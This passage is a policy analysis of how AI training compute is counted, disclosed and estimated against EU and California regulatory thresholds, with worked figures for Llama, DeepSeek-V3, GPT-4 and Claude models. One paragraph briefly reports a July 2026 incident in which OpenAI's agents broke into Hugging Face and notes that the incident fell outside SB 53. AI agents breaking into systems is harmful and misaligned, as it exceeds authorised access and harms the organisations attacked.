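A model can fall above or below a threshold depending on which operations the developer counts. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that such technical ambiguities can create loopholes. They argue for standards that companies can apply consistently and that don't discourage them from reducing risks. The EU avoids discouraging safety tests by leaving them out of the count, so a developer near the threshold has no reason to test less.

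The following table gives a made-up example for a threshold of 10^26 operations. Each row adds one item to the total above it.

| Item | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.0 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.0 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| Training a model to score answers | 0.2 × 10^25 | 1.07 × 10^26 |
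| Repeating calculations to save memory | 2.3 × 10^25 | 1.30 × 10^26 |

If the developer counts only pretraining, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, the model is well below the line. The EU's method counts the first three rows, which puts the model just above it. California clearly counts the first two rows, but its law does not explain whether producing training data, the third row, is part of "computing for the original training run". The answer determines whether the developer in this example has a frontier model.

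Reinforcement learning causes a similar problem, because both the model's attempts at tasks and the updates to its parameters take compute. If three quarters of the 2 × 10^25 operations are used for the attempts, counting only the updates would reduce the reinforcement learning count to 5 × 10^24. SB 53 refers to computing "for" reinforcement learning, which seems broad enough to include the attempts. The EU requires companies to count the compute used to generate private data, including discarded samples, which also suggests that the attempts should count.

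The last row matters most to developers who count chip time. A utilisation figure that includes repeated work overstates pretraining compute by about a third. The EU tells developers to exclude that work, but California's text does not mention it, so a developer could reasonably argue that the "computing power" used for a training run means everything the chips did.

Developers can also disagree about what counts as one model. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a company develops from one large pretraining run as the same model. Suppose a company pretrains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then makes five specialised versions, using 5 × 10^23 FLOP for each. Counted separately, each version took 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, including pretraining. Read literally, however, the guidelines might require adding the compute for all five versions to the pretraining run, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP,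 which is above the threshold. The guidelines do not work through such a case.

These disputes matter only near a threshold. No reasonable method would put a model pretrained with 5 × 10^26 operations below 10^26. But a developer close to the threshold could choose its methods to stay below it.

### How many models will be above each number?

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. It bases the forecast on 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models.

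They first projected that the total compute available for AI would grow by about 4.1 times a year. This rate is a weighted average of the growth of 6.3 times a year they found in the database and a separate forecast of 3.4 times a year based on chip production and efficiency. They gave the forecast three times as much weight as the database figure.

Kumar and Manning then assumed that developers would use 40% of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments, answering users' questions and other work. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In past years, models at least a tenth as large as the year's largest had used about 90% of the training compute, and they assumed that similar patterns would continue.

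The share of a year's training compute that goes to the largest run was a major uncertainty. If it is half, there can be at most two models that large, but if it is 5%, there could be 20. Kumar and Manning ran the forecast 1,000 times with different values for this share and other uncertain quantities. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

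| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The early counts fit the forecast fairly well. Epoch AI counted 4 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 and 24 a year later, close to the 23 that Kumar and Manning's method gives for 2024. By April 2025 the count was about 30, including six from the previous two months, and 2 models had passed 10^26. At three more a month, the number above 10^25 would have reached about 54 by the end of 2025, within the forecast range but above the median, though two months is a short period for judging a trend.

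Kumar and Manning also tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and their ranges contained every observed count. However, the data they used to build the method included those years, which weakens the test. Some of the ranges were also very wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, the range was 36 to 128, and the observed count was 54.

The forecast is probably more likely to undercount models than to overcount them, because the database leaves out obscure ones. The number of models that a law would cover is less clear. Some developers will release models only in China, and some models may generate only images or video, which according to the paper might put them outside the AI Act. But companies that modify existing models could add to the total.

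The number of regulated companies will grow more slowly than the number of models. California counts a company as a frontier developer only once, even if it trains ten models above 10^26 operations. The EU's work grows with every covered model, because each needs its own notification and risk assessment.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that would rise with the largest training run. Their median forecast was that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

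## What have developers disclosed about their training compute?

Counting the models above a threshold requires a compute figure for each one, but developers largely decide how much to publish. The table lists the kinds of disclosure from most to least informative.

| What the developer published | Example | What it implies about the total |
|---|---|---|
| A total and its inputs | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining |
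| Inputs without a total | LLaMA-65B | about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| A ratio to a rival's model | Inflection-2.5 | 3.3 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, using Epoch AI's range for GPT-4 |
| Which side of a line the model is on | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | less than 10^26 FLOP |
| Nothing | GPT-4 | nothing |

### From a full figure to silence

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, a July 2024 paper from Meta, gives the pretraining compute of Llama 3.1 405B as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 15 times PaLM's. Multiplying 6 by the model's 405 billion parameters and its 15.6 trillion training tokens, both also disclosed by Meta, produces the same total. As with PaLM, the published total probably comes from this same formula, so chip time is a better check. Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours and a utilisation of 38% to 43%, which together imply 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10% to 24% more than the published total. The gap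 is smaller than PaLM's and may also come from downtime.

Llama 3.1 405B therefore probably falls between the European and American thresholds. Meta's total covers only pretraining, but later training would have needed about 1.6 times the pretraining compute to take the model past 10^26 FLOP. The total does not show how much compute Meta used for experiments and trial runs.

Meta had disclosed less about LLaMA-65B in February 2023, giving its 65 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion training tokens and about 1.02 million A100-hours, but no total. The parameters and tokens imply 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the chip-hours imply the same total if utilisation was about 48%, which is within the usual range. Because the two estimates agree, a reader hardly needs the total. DeepSeek also published both kinds of input for DeepSeek-V3. Partial inputs are much less useful. Inflection said it had trained Inflection-1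 on "thousands" of H100s but didn't say for how long, so its statement sets no limit on the total.

When a company compares its training compute with a rival's, as in Inflection's claim to have used 40% of GPT-4's, the resulting figure is only as precise as the reader's estimate of the rival's compute. Ratios between a company's own models are more reliable because the company knows both totals, but they give an absolute figure only if the company has published one of those totals.

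The statement about Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from a correction. The writer Ethan Mollick reported in a March 2025 note, quoted by Willison (2025), that Anthropic had contacted him after he published an article. The company told him that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars to train", though future models would be much bigger.

The word "considered" makes the first part of the statement vague. People also use "10^26 FLOP model" loosely for a generation of models, and Anthropic did not explain what it had counted. The cost is more informative. If "a few tens of millions" means $20 million to $40 million, then at the earlier prices of $7 million and $13 million per 10^25 FLOP, the total would be between about 1.5 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was therefore probably above the EU's threshold, which Anthropic's statement did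 not mention. The estimate is rough because Anthropic may have paid different prices and the cost may include more than the final run.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's training compute, size, hardware and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. OpenAI did disclose some relative figures, writing that it had predicted parts of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. That helps readers judge how well OpenAI could forecast performance, but it doesn't give the absolute compute for GPT-4 or the smaller models.

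A developer that doesn't disclose its training compute hasn't necessarily done a large training run. Inflection published no total for Inflection-1, which probably used less than half of PaLM's compute. A company can have as much reason to hide an unusually small total as a large one, since competitors could learn from a small total how efficient its methods are.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by researchers at Stanford University, tracks how openly companies describe their main models. A company gets one point for each of 100 items it discloses, including training compute. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition. Training compute was among the subjects on which companies were least open in that edition. The fall is hard to interpret because the 2025 edition covered a different set of companies and changed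 many of the questions. A point shows only that a company disclosed an item, not that the disclosure was accurate.

### Anthropic's statements of December 2026

Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December (Kaplan, 2026). According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, the post stated that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many had used far less. The post also gave Anthropic's log-perplexity figures, after OpenAI had published its own.

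Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the same statement on X that day and added that outsiders often overestimated how much compute Anthropic used. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese AI publication 机器之心, gives the fullest account of both posts. It reports that Kaplan said better algorithms had contributed so much to recent progress that total training compute had become a much worse guide to capability than log-perplexity. He thought a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its research. He still considered compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

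On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) summarised McCandlish's statement too broadly, as meaning that most of Anthropic's frontier models were below the line. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that McCandlish had referred to most of the Claude models released that year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Anthropic's 2026 models ranged from the small Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2, its strongest released model at the time, so most of them could be below 10^26 FLOP even if the strongest was well above it.

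Nesov had no compute figures for any of the models, so he had to guess which were the exceptions. He thought the Mythos and Fable models could have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 as well, while several earlier Opus models had used less. That is a plausible division between larger and smaller models.

The statement also covers only released models. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's charts included three models that Anthropic had not released, from August, September and November 2026. The November model was the strongest the company was using internally. Under California's SB 53, a single model above 10^26 operations, released or not, would make Anthropic a frontier developer. The word "most" suggests there was at least one.

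Whether Anthropic counted only pretraining compute matters more than it would have a few years earlier. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, but notes that developers now rely heavily on other methods, including distillation, synthetic data and later training in reasoning. A claim about pretraining alone could therefore leave out much of a 2026 model's compute. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that his figure included reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

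That clarification settles the largest question about the count, but it does not cover private synthetic data, which the EU would include. Leaving out that data could keep a model's count just below 10^26 FLOP, though it makes little difference for models that used far less compute.

IT之家 reports that Anthropic had supported SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a starting point, but since June 2026 had recommended lowering it to 10^25 for large developers. In McCandlish's post, he expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers and to bring more Claude models under the rules. This implies that Anthropic expected to have models between the two thresholds, so some Claude models released in 2026 were probably in that range and would fall under the EU's presumption of systemic risk.

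Anthropic stood to gain from the disclosure. McCandlish attributed the expected effect to Anthropic training more efficiently than its competitors, while acknowledging that the company could not see their figures. Inflection had also used low compute to advertise its methods. But Anthropic was arguing for a rule that would cover more of its own models, so it probably did not publish the figure to avoid regulation.

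McCandlish also mentioned the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to IT之家, he said that relying only on the 10^26 threshold had left the incident outside regulation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) had reported in September that SB 53 did not apply to the attack. McCandlish was apparently repeating a point from an expert review of California's AI rules, which Governor Newsom released on 18 November, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

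His remark does not disclose OpenAI's compute. If SB 53 did not apply because of the threshold, the models involved had used no more than 10^26 operations. But SB 53 also limits which incidents a developer has to report, so the attack could have fallen outside the law even if the models were above the threshold.

### Why companies keep the figure secret

Companies that withhold compute figures usually cite competition. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, explains that a planned compute total can help competitors estimate a model's performance and the company's costs. Once the model is on the market, the total also reveals the developer's efficiency, because competitors can see how much compute it needed to reach the model's test scores.

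Outsiders can learn a good deal from being told only which side of a line a model falls on. Before Anthropic's posts, Nesov had guessed that the company trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. Afterwards he combined the new limit with his assumptions about Anthropic's running costs and profit margins. He cut his estimate of the computing power used for training from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000, and his estimate of the parameters used for each token from about 650 billion to 450 billion. His new figures may be wrong too, but a competitor with better information about costs could do the same calculation.

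Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged a similar drawback when he published the company's log-perplexity figures in November 2026. He wrote that doing so "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern. McCandlish gave much the same reason for disclosing Anthropic's compute. Both companies had kept such figures private for years, which suggests that they took the drawback seriously. They also chose which figures to release and when, so their decisions are weak evidence that publishing every model's total would be harmless.

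The safety reason OpenAI gave in 2023 is harder to assess. Other developers may learn from a low compute figure that they need fewer chips than they thought, which could encourage more of them to try to train a similar model. backslashN similarly concluded from Anthropic's statement that international agreements based on monitoring large clusters might not work for long, because smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon train dangerous models. Nesov replied that this depended on how much compute the dangerous abilities required. If Fable 5 had needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods were three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it.

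Their disagreement is also a reason to disclose training compute. People who design limits on training need to know how much compute the strongest models use, and a limit based on a guess could be several times too high. Some of the risk from publishing these figures would exist anyway, because the more efficient methods work whether or not the public knows how little compute they need.

Belfield also argues that a compute figure helps governments and the public know when a training run will cross a threshold, and lets outsiders estimate energy use and emissions. The figure helps to check other claims too, because scaling laws relate compute, the amount of data and expected capability, so figures that do not fit together should raise questions. He does not think reporting would be much of a burden, since a company planning an expensive training run already has the information.

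The case for publishing a model's training compute is strongest where a legal duty depends on it. If a developer publishes no SB 53 transparency report for a new model, the public cannot tell whether the model was below the threshold or the developer broke the law. Secrecy has the most commercial value before and just after release, when competitors can still act on the information. Delaying publication would reduce the commercial harm to the developer but would also make the figure less useful to anyone preparing for the model.

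### Telling a regulator

A company can give its compute total to a regulator without publishing it. Sixteen companies accepted this distinction in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. They promised to be open with the public unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They also promised to share more detailed information with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Belfield notes that exchanging information privately with competitors can raise problems under competition law, but that telling the public or a government should not.

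In the EU, developers report their training compute to the Commission confidentially, so it can apply the law without revealing the figures to competitors. But outsiders have to trust that the Commission has received the right notifications and treated similar companies alike.

A regulator could confirm that a model is above a compute threshold while withholding the total. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did something similar when it examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR still published its main conclusions and told readers which of them depended on the missing evidence.

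A company could also announce which thresholds each model exceeds and give the exact training compute only to the regulator. That would reveal more than Anthropic's statement about "most" of its models, but it would settle which duties apply to each model.

Some newer proposals concern quantities other than training compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company divides its compute between uses. The California review recommends that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Both figures could help people follow the pace of AI research, but a company could report them without revealing whether it had trained any particular model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

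## How do outsiders estimate compute that is not published?

When a developer publishes a training-compute total, Epoch AI records it in its database. Otherwise, its researchers estimate the total in one of three ways. They count operations from the model's size and training data, multiply the number of chips by the training time, or work backwards from the model's test scores.

Operations are usually counted with the rule 6 × parameters × tokens, but Epoch AI can also add them up layer by layer. It does this for the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the design behind most language models. The layers total about 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token for the forward pass. Multiplying by three to include the backward pass, and by the 7.5 billion tokens processed, gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The rule gives 9.6 × 10^18, over a third more, mainly because 62 million of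 the model's 213 million parameters are in tables that need almost no arithmetic. These tables make up a much smaller share of today's large models, so the rule is more accurate for those models.

Estimates from chip time often need assumptions. OpenAI disclosed that training its 2020 image model ImageGPT took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation, and it assumed 16-bit numbers because a large company was training the model in 2020. This gave 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, but at 50% utilisation the total would be 1.35 × 10^22. A wrong guess about how the chip did its arithmetic can cause a larger error. Epoch AI thinks it could change the estimate by a factor of four for MedBERT, a medical model trained for a week on one chip.

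Sometimes outsiders have only a model's training cost to work from. For Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, Epoch AI divided the training cost by a cloud provider's rental price to get chip-hours, then used those to estimate the compute.

### Working backwards from test scores

If a developer has published nothing about size, data, chips or cost, Epoch AI can still use the model's performance. For language models the procedure has four steps:

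1. Collect test scores for many models, including some with known training compute.
2. For each test, fit an S-shaped curve that relates score to compute.
3. Find the point on each curve that matches the unknown model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Take the median of the results from all the tests.

The curves give a good estimate only if the unknown model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the known ones. Epoch AI therefore used only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family when it estimated the training compute of leading models from 2024. It does not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores also depend on the compute they use while answering.

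To test the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute one at a time and estimated each from the rest. These are four of the results:

| Model | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
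| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |

Across the test, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. That is good for a method that needs no information from the developer, but two of the four errors would have put a model on the wrong side of a line. DeepSeek-V2 used less compute than PaLM but was estimated to have used more, and Qwen-2.5 72B was below the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold but was estimated to be above it.

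Estimates based on benchmark scores will be too high for a model that performs unusually well for its compute and too low for one that performs poorly. GPT-4.5 may be a case of underestimation. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP from its scores. In a later analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, that implies between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the 10^26 line, while the estimate from scores is below it.

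### Confidence ranges

Epoch AI labels each estimate by how much its researchers had to assume. Each label stands for a 90% range around the recorded figure.

| Label | Range | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | published size and data, or chip-hours with an assumed utilisation |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | chip time with a further gap, such as an unknown number format |
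| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | plausible guesses about hardware and training time |

The method does not directly determine the label, so an estimate from chip time can fall in any of the three rows. Estimates from test scores have no fixed label in this scheme. Epoch AI calls them "fairly speculative", although their measured error is much smaller than a factor of 31. The reason may be that the error was measured on models whose compute was known, and developers that publish compute figures may differ from those that don't.

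### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published enough about DeepSeek-V3 for anyone to estimate its compute in two ways and compare the results. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This estimate is about 1.3 times PaLM's total and a third of the EU threshold. Someone who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times the correct figure and well above the threshold.

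DeepSeek also reported 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips but the same 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. Dividing the operations by the most those chips could have done gives the utilisation:

3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (2.788 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion) ≈ 33%

DeepSeek spent 119,000 of the hours teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Counting only the remaining 2.664 million pretraining hours gives about 35%. Both percentages are within the usual range of 30% to 50%.

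DeepSeek did part of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high. Measured against that peak, utilization falls from 33% to about 17%. Since DeepSeek mixed formats, the fairest figure is somewhere between the two. The choice of peak doesn't change the operation count, only how efficiently DeepSeek seems to have used its chips.

If DeepSeek had published only its chip-hours, the estimated total would depend on whether the calculation used the chips' 16-bit or 8-bit peak speed. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, the pretraining hours imply 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP with the 16-bit peak and 7.6 × 10^24 with the 8-bit peak. The second figure is more than twice the count from parameters and tokens, but both are still between PaLM's total and 10^25 FLOP.

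The two methods agree, which is good evidence that the published figures are consistent with each other. DeepSeek could not have trained on ten times as many tokens in the hours it reported, because the chips would have had to exceed even their 8-bit peak. But if a company reported half its true tokens and half its true hours, the implied utilisation would not change, so the comparison would not detect the misstatement. Because DeepSeek released the model, others can count its parameters, but they cannot check the tokens or hours this way.

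The chip-hours may also be less independent than a logged total, because DeepSeek may have calculated them from the token count. It says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and multiplying that rate by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the pretraining figure. A calculation from a steady rate would leave out time lost to failures, which inflated the chip-time estimate for PaLM. DeepSeek may have lost little time, though, since it says it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model.

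### The dispute over DeepSeek's costs

DeepSeek priced V3's training at $5.576 million, assuming an H800 rents for $2 an hour. It said this excluded earlier research and trial runs. The figure also excludes the cost of developing DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, whose reasoning ability the company distilled into V3.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed with people who took the low price as a sign that DeepSeek had far surpassed American companies. In an essay covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*, he accepted that DeepSeek had nearly matched American models from seven to ten months earlier for much less money, but thought people had greatly exaggerated the saving. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek reportedly had about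 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion.

The $5.6 million is DeepSeek's estimate of the cost of renting the 2,048 chips used for V3 for under two months, while the $1 billion is the value of the whole reported stock. Those 2,048 chips are about 4% of the stock and, at the reported value of about $20,000 each, would have cost roughly $41 million to buy. The rest could have been used for experiments, for other models and to serve users.

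A fairer comparison is with another final training run. Amodei put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". If that means $20 million to $40 million, it cost about four to seven times as much as DeepSeek-V3. If costs fall fourfold each year, they would drop by a factor of two to three in seven to ten months, which would account for much of the difference. Amodei runs a competitor and argued in the same essay for limits on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but DeepSeek's own list of excluded costs supports his main point.

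### GPT-4

Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 comes from the chip-time method, and every input is second-hand. Transformer traces the usual figures to leaked data analysed by the research company SemiAnalysis, which suggested that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a web page that reproduces leaked details, adds a utilisation of 32% to 36% and a total of about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP. With the middle of each range:

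25,000 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × 312 trillion FLOP/s × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The leaked total fits the other leaked figures, which give 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP at their lowest values and 2.4 × 10^25 at their highest. This is weak confirmation, because whoever wrote the figures down could have calculated one from the rest. The cost fits less well. The page lists about $63 million at about $1 per chip-hour, which implies about 63 million chip-hours, but 25,000 chips would use only 54 to 60 million in 90 to 100 days.

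People who accept the leaked hardware figures disagree mostly about utilisation. In *A Really Big Computer*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), calculated 3 × 10^25 FLOP from 25,000 A100s running for about 90 days, which implies about 49% utilisation. The leaked account gives a lower utilisation, which it attributes partly to frequent failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved versions of the model.

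If the chip count and training time are right, utilisation hardly affects whether the run crossed the legal thresholds. Even at 100% utilisation, the chips could have performed only 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is below the 10^26 threshold. To stay under the 10^25 threshold in 90 days, they would have had to run at about 16% utilisation or less, which is lower than GPT-3's 21%.

The larger risk is that the leak itself is wrong. The Future of Life Institute was already quoting a similar total from Epoch AI in April 2023, three months before SemiAnalysis published its account. This agreement supports the leak only if the earlier estimate used different evidence, and both may come from the same rumour, since reports of a 25,000-chip cluster were circulating by then.

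Epoch AI's documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a compute estimate that would typically be "speculative". Taken literally, that label's factor of 31 in each direction would allow anything from 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so GPT-4 could fall on either side of any line from PaLM's to 10^26. Epoch's published 90% range for GPT-4 is much narrower, from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. It is also more useful, but it depends on the leaked hardware details being roughly right.

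Later work often uses the central figure without that range. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates for Epoch AI that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs of GPT-4's size each month. The number would be about 11 at the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4's training compute and about 59 at the bottom.

### When does an error change the answer?

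If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, it shows which side of a line a model is on only when it is more than three times the line or less than a third of it. The table applies this test to five models, using the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 calculated above and Epoch AI's estimates for the other four.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Range if wrong by up to 3 times | PaLM's total | 10^25 | 10^26 |
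|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 to 9.9 × 10^24 | unclear | below | below |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25 | above | unclear | below |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^24 to 6.3 × 10^25 | above | unclear | below |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^25 to 4.5 × 10^26 | above | above | unclear |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^27 | above | above | above |

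xAI's Grok-3 is the clear case. Epoch AI based its estimate on the training time, the available hardware and statements from xAI and Elon Musk. Even if the figure is three times too high, Grok-3 is above all three lines.

Mistral Large's estimated training compute is 10% above the EU's legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and assuming a slightly different rental price would put the estimate below it. The estimate is still precise enough for a comparison with PaLM like the one in Inflection's memo.

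A factor-of-three margin of error is too wide for DeepSeek-V3. Its parameters, tokens and chip-hours are consistent with one another, and the model would fall below PaLM only if its operation count were more than 20% too high. Claude Opus 4 needs a wider margin, since Epoch AI labels its compute estimate speculative.

Borderline cases are common. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it thought were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that were probably below the threshold but that it could not confidently rule out. It gave no compute total for some of the 33. For example, it included OpenAI's video generator Sora because Sora's output was better than that of a Meta model trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and because OpenAI had the chips for a larger run.

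### Do outsiders overestimate Claude?

Sam McCandlish's statement in December 2026 that outsiders often overestimate Anthropic's compute can be compared with published estimates. Epoch AI's 2025 list gives these figures:

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | test scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | test scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Anthropic's remark about its cost |
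| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | comparison with earlier models |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | comparison with earlier models |

McCandlish's claim that most Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP was about 2026 releases. The models in the table came out in 2024 and 2025, so the claim does not show that any of their figures is too high. Only the figure for Opus 4 is above 10^26, and Epoch AI thought the total was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Epoch AI had no direct evidence about the training run, but reasoned that Opus 4 was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and might be comparable with GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

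The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has some independent support. Amodei said the model cost "a few $10M's", which would buy between about 1.5 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP at the prices used earlier for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimate from test scores falls in the middle of that range. The Decoder notes that Amodei was responding to claims that the model had cost billions.

Vladimir Nesov's earlier guess of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Opus 4 models is a better test, because several of them came out in 2026. In his comment on backslashN's post, he concluded that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 had probably used less than 10^26 FLOP. If so, his earlier guess was at least three times too high.

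Nesov lowered his estimate of the parameters used for each token from 650 billion to 450 billion and halved the training tokens per parameter from 120 to 60. Together these changes reduce his total from 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP to 7.3 × 10^25. He also assumed 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic, and lower utilisation when Anthropic's chips answer users. He chose the new values to fit Anthropic's statement, so they don't confirm it. But both sets of assumptions had seemed reasonable to a careful outsider, and their totals differ by a factor of four.

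Outsiders are likely to overestimate training compute when a developer is unusually efficient, as Anthropic believes it is. They would infer a larger training run from its test scores than it had needed. Estimates based on its stock of chips could also be too high, because companies use many of their chips for experiments and for answering users. Epoch AI thinks the final training run for OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more in total, including experiments.

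Nesov also lowered his compute forecast for Anthropic's next large model from 6 × 10^27 to about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The company had delayed that model's pretraining until January 2027. Both forecasts are far above 10^26 FLOP, so a fourfold error would not change which American rules apply to the model.

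## Can anyone check a company's compute claim?

Outside estimates of training compute are often wrong by a factor of two or more, so checking a claim near a threshold requires evidence from the company, its suppliers or its chips. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it trained its new model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold in American laws. That figure could be wrong. The developer could also have done a larger run that it did not report, which would make it a frontier developer under California's law anyway. Or the reported run could have produced a different model from the one on sale.

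Anyone checking a company's compute claim has to ask whether the run was as large as stated, whether the company reported every relevant run, and whether the released model came from the reported run. Evidence on one of these questions may be useless for another.

| Evidence | Size of the reported run | Unreported runs | Origin of the released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's training logs | yes | only if the logs are complete | yes, if they identify the final weights |
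| Cloud bills and electricity data | roughly | some signs | no |
| Chip logs with random inspections | yes, with training records | yes, on monitored chips | partly |
| Tests of a training record | yes | no | yes |
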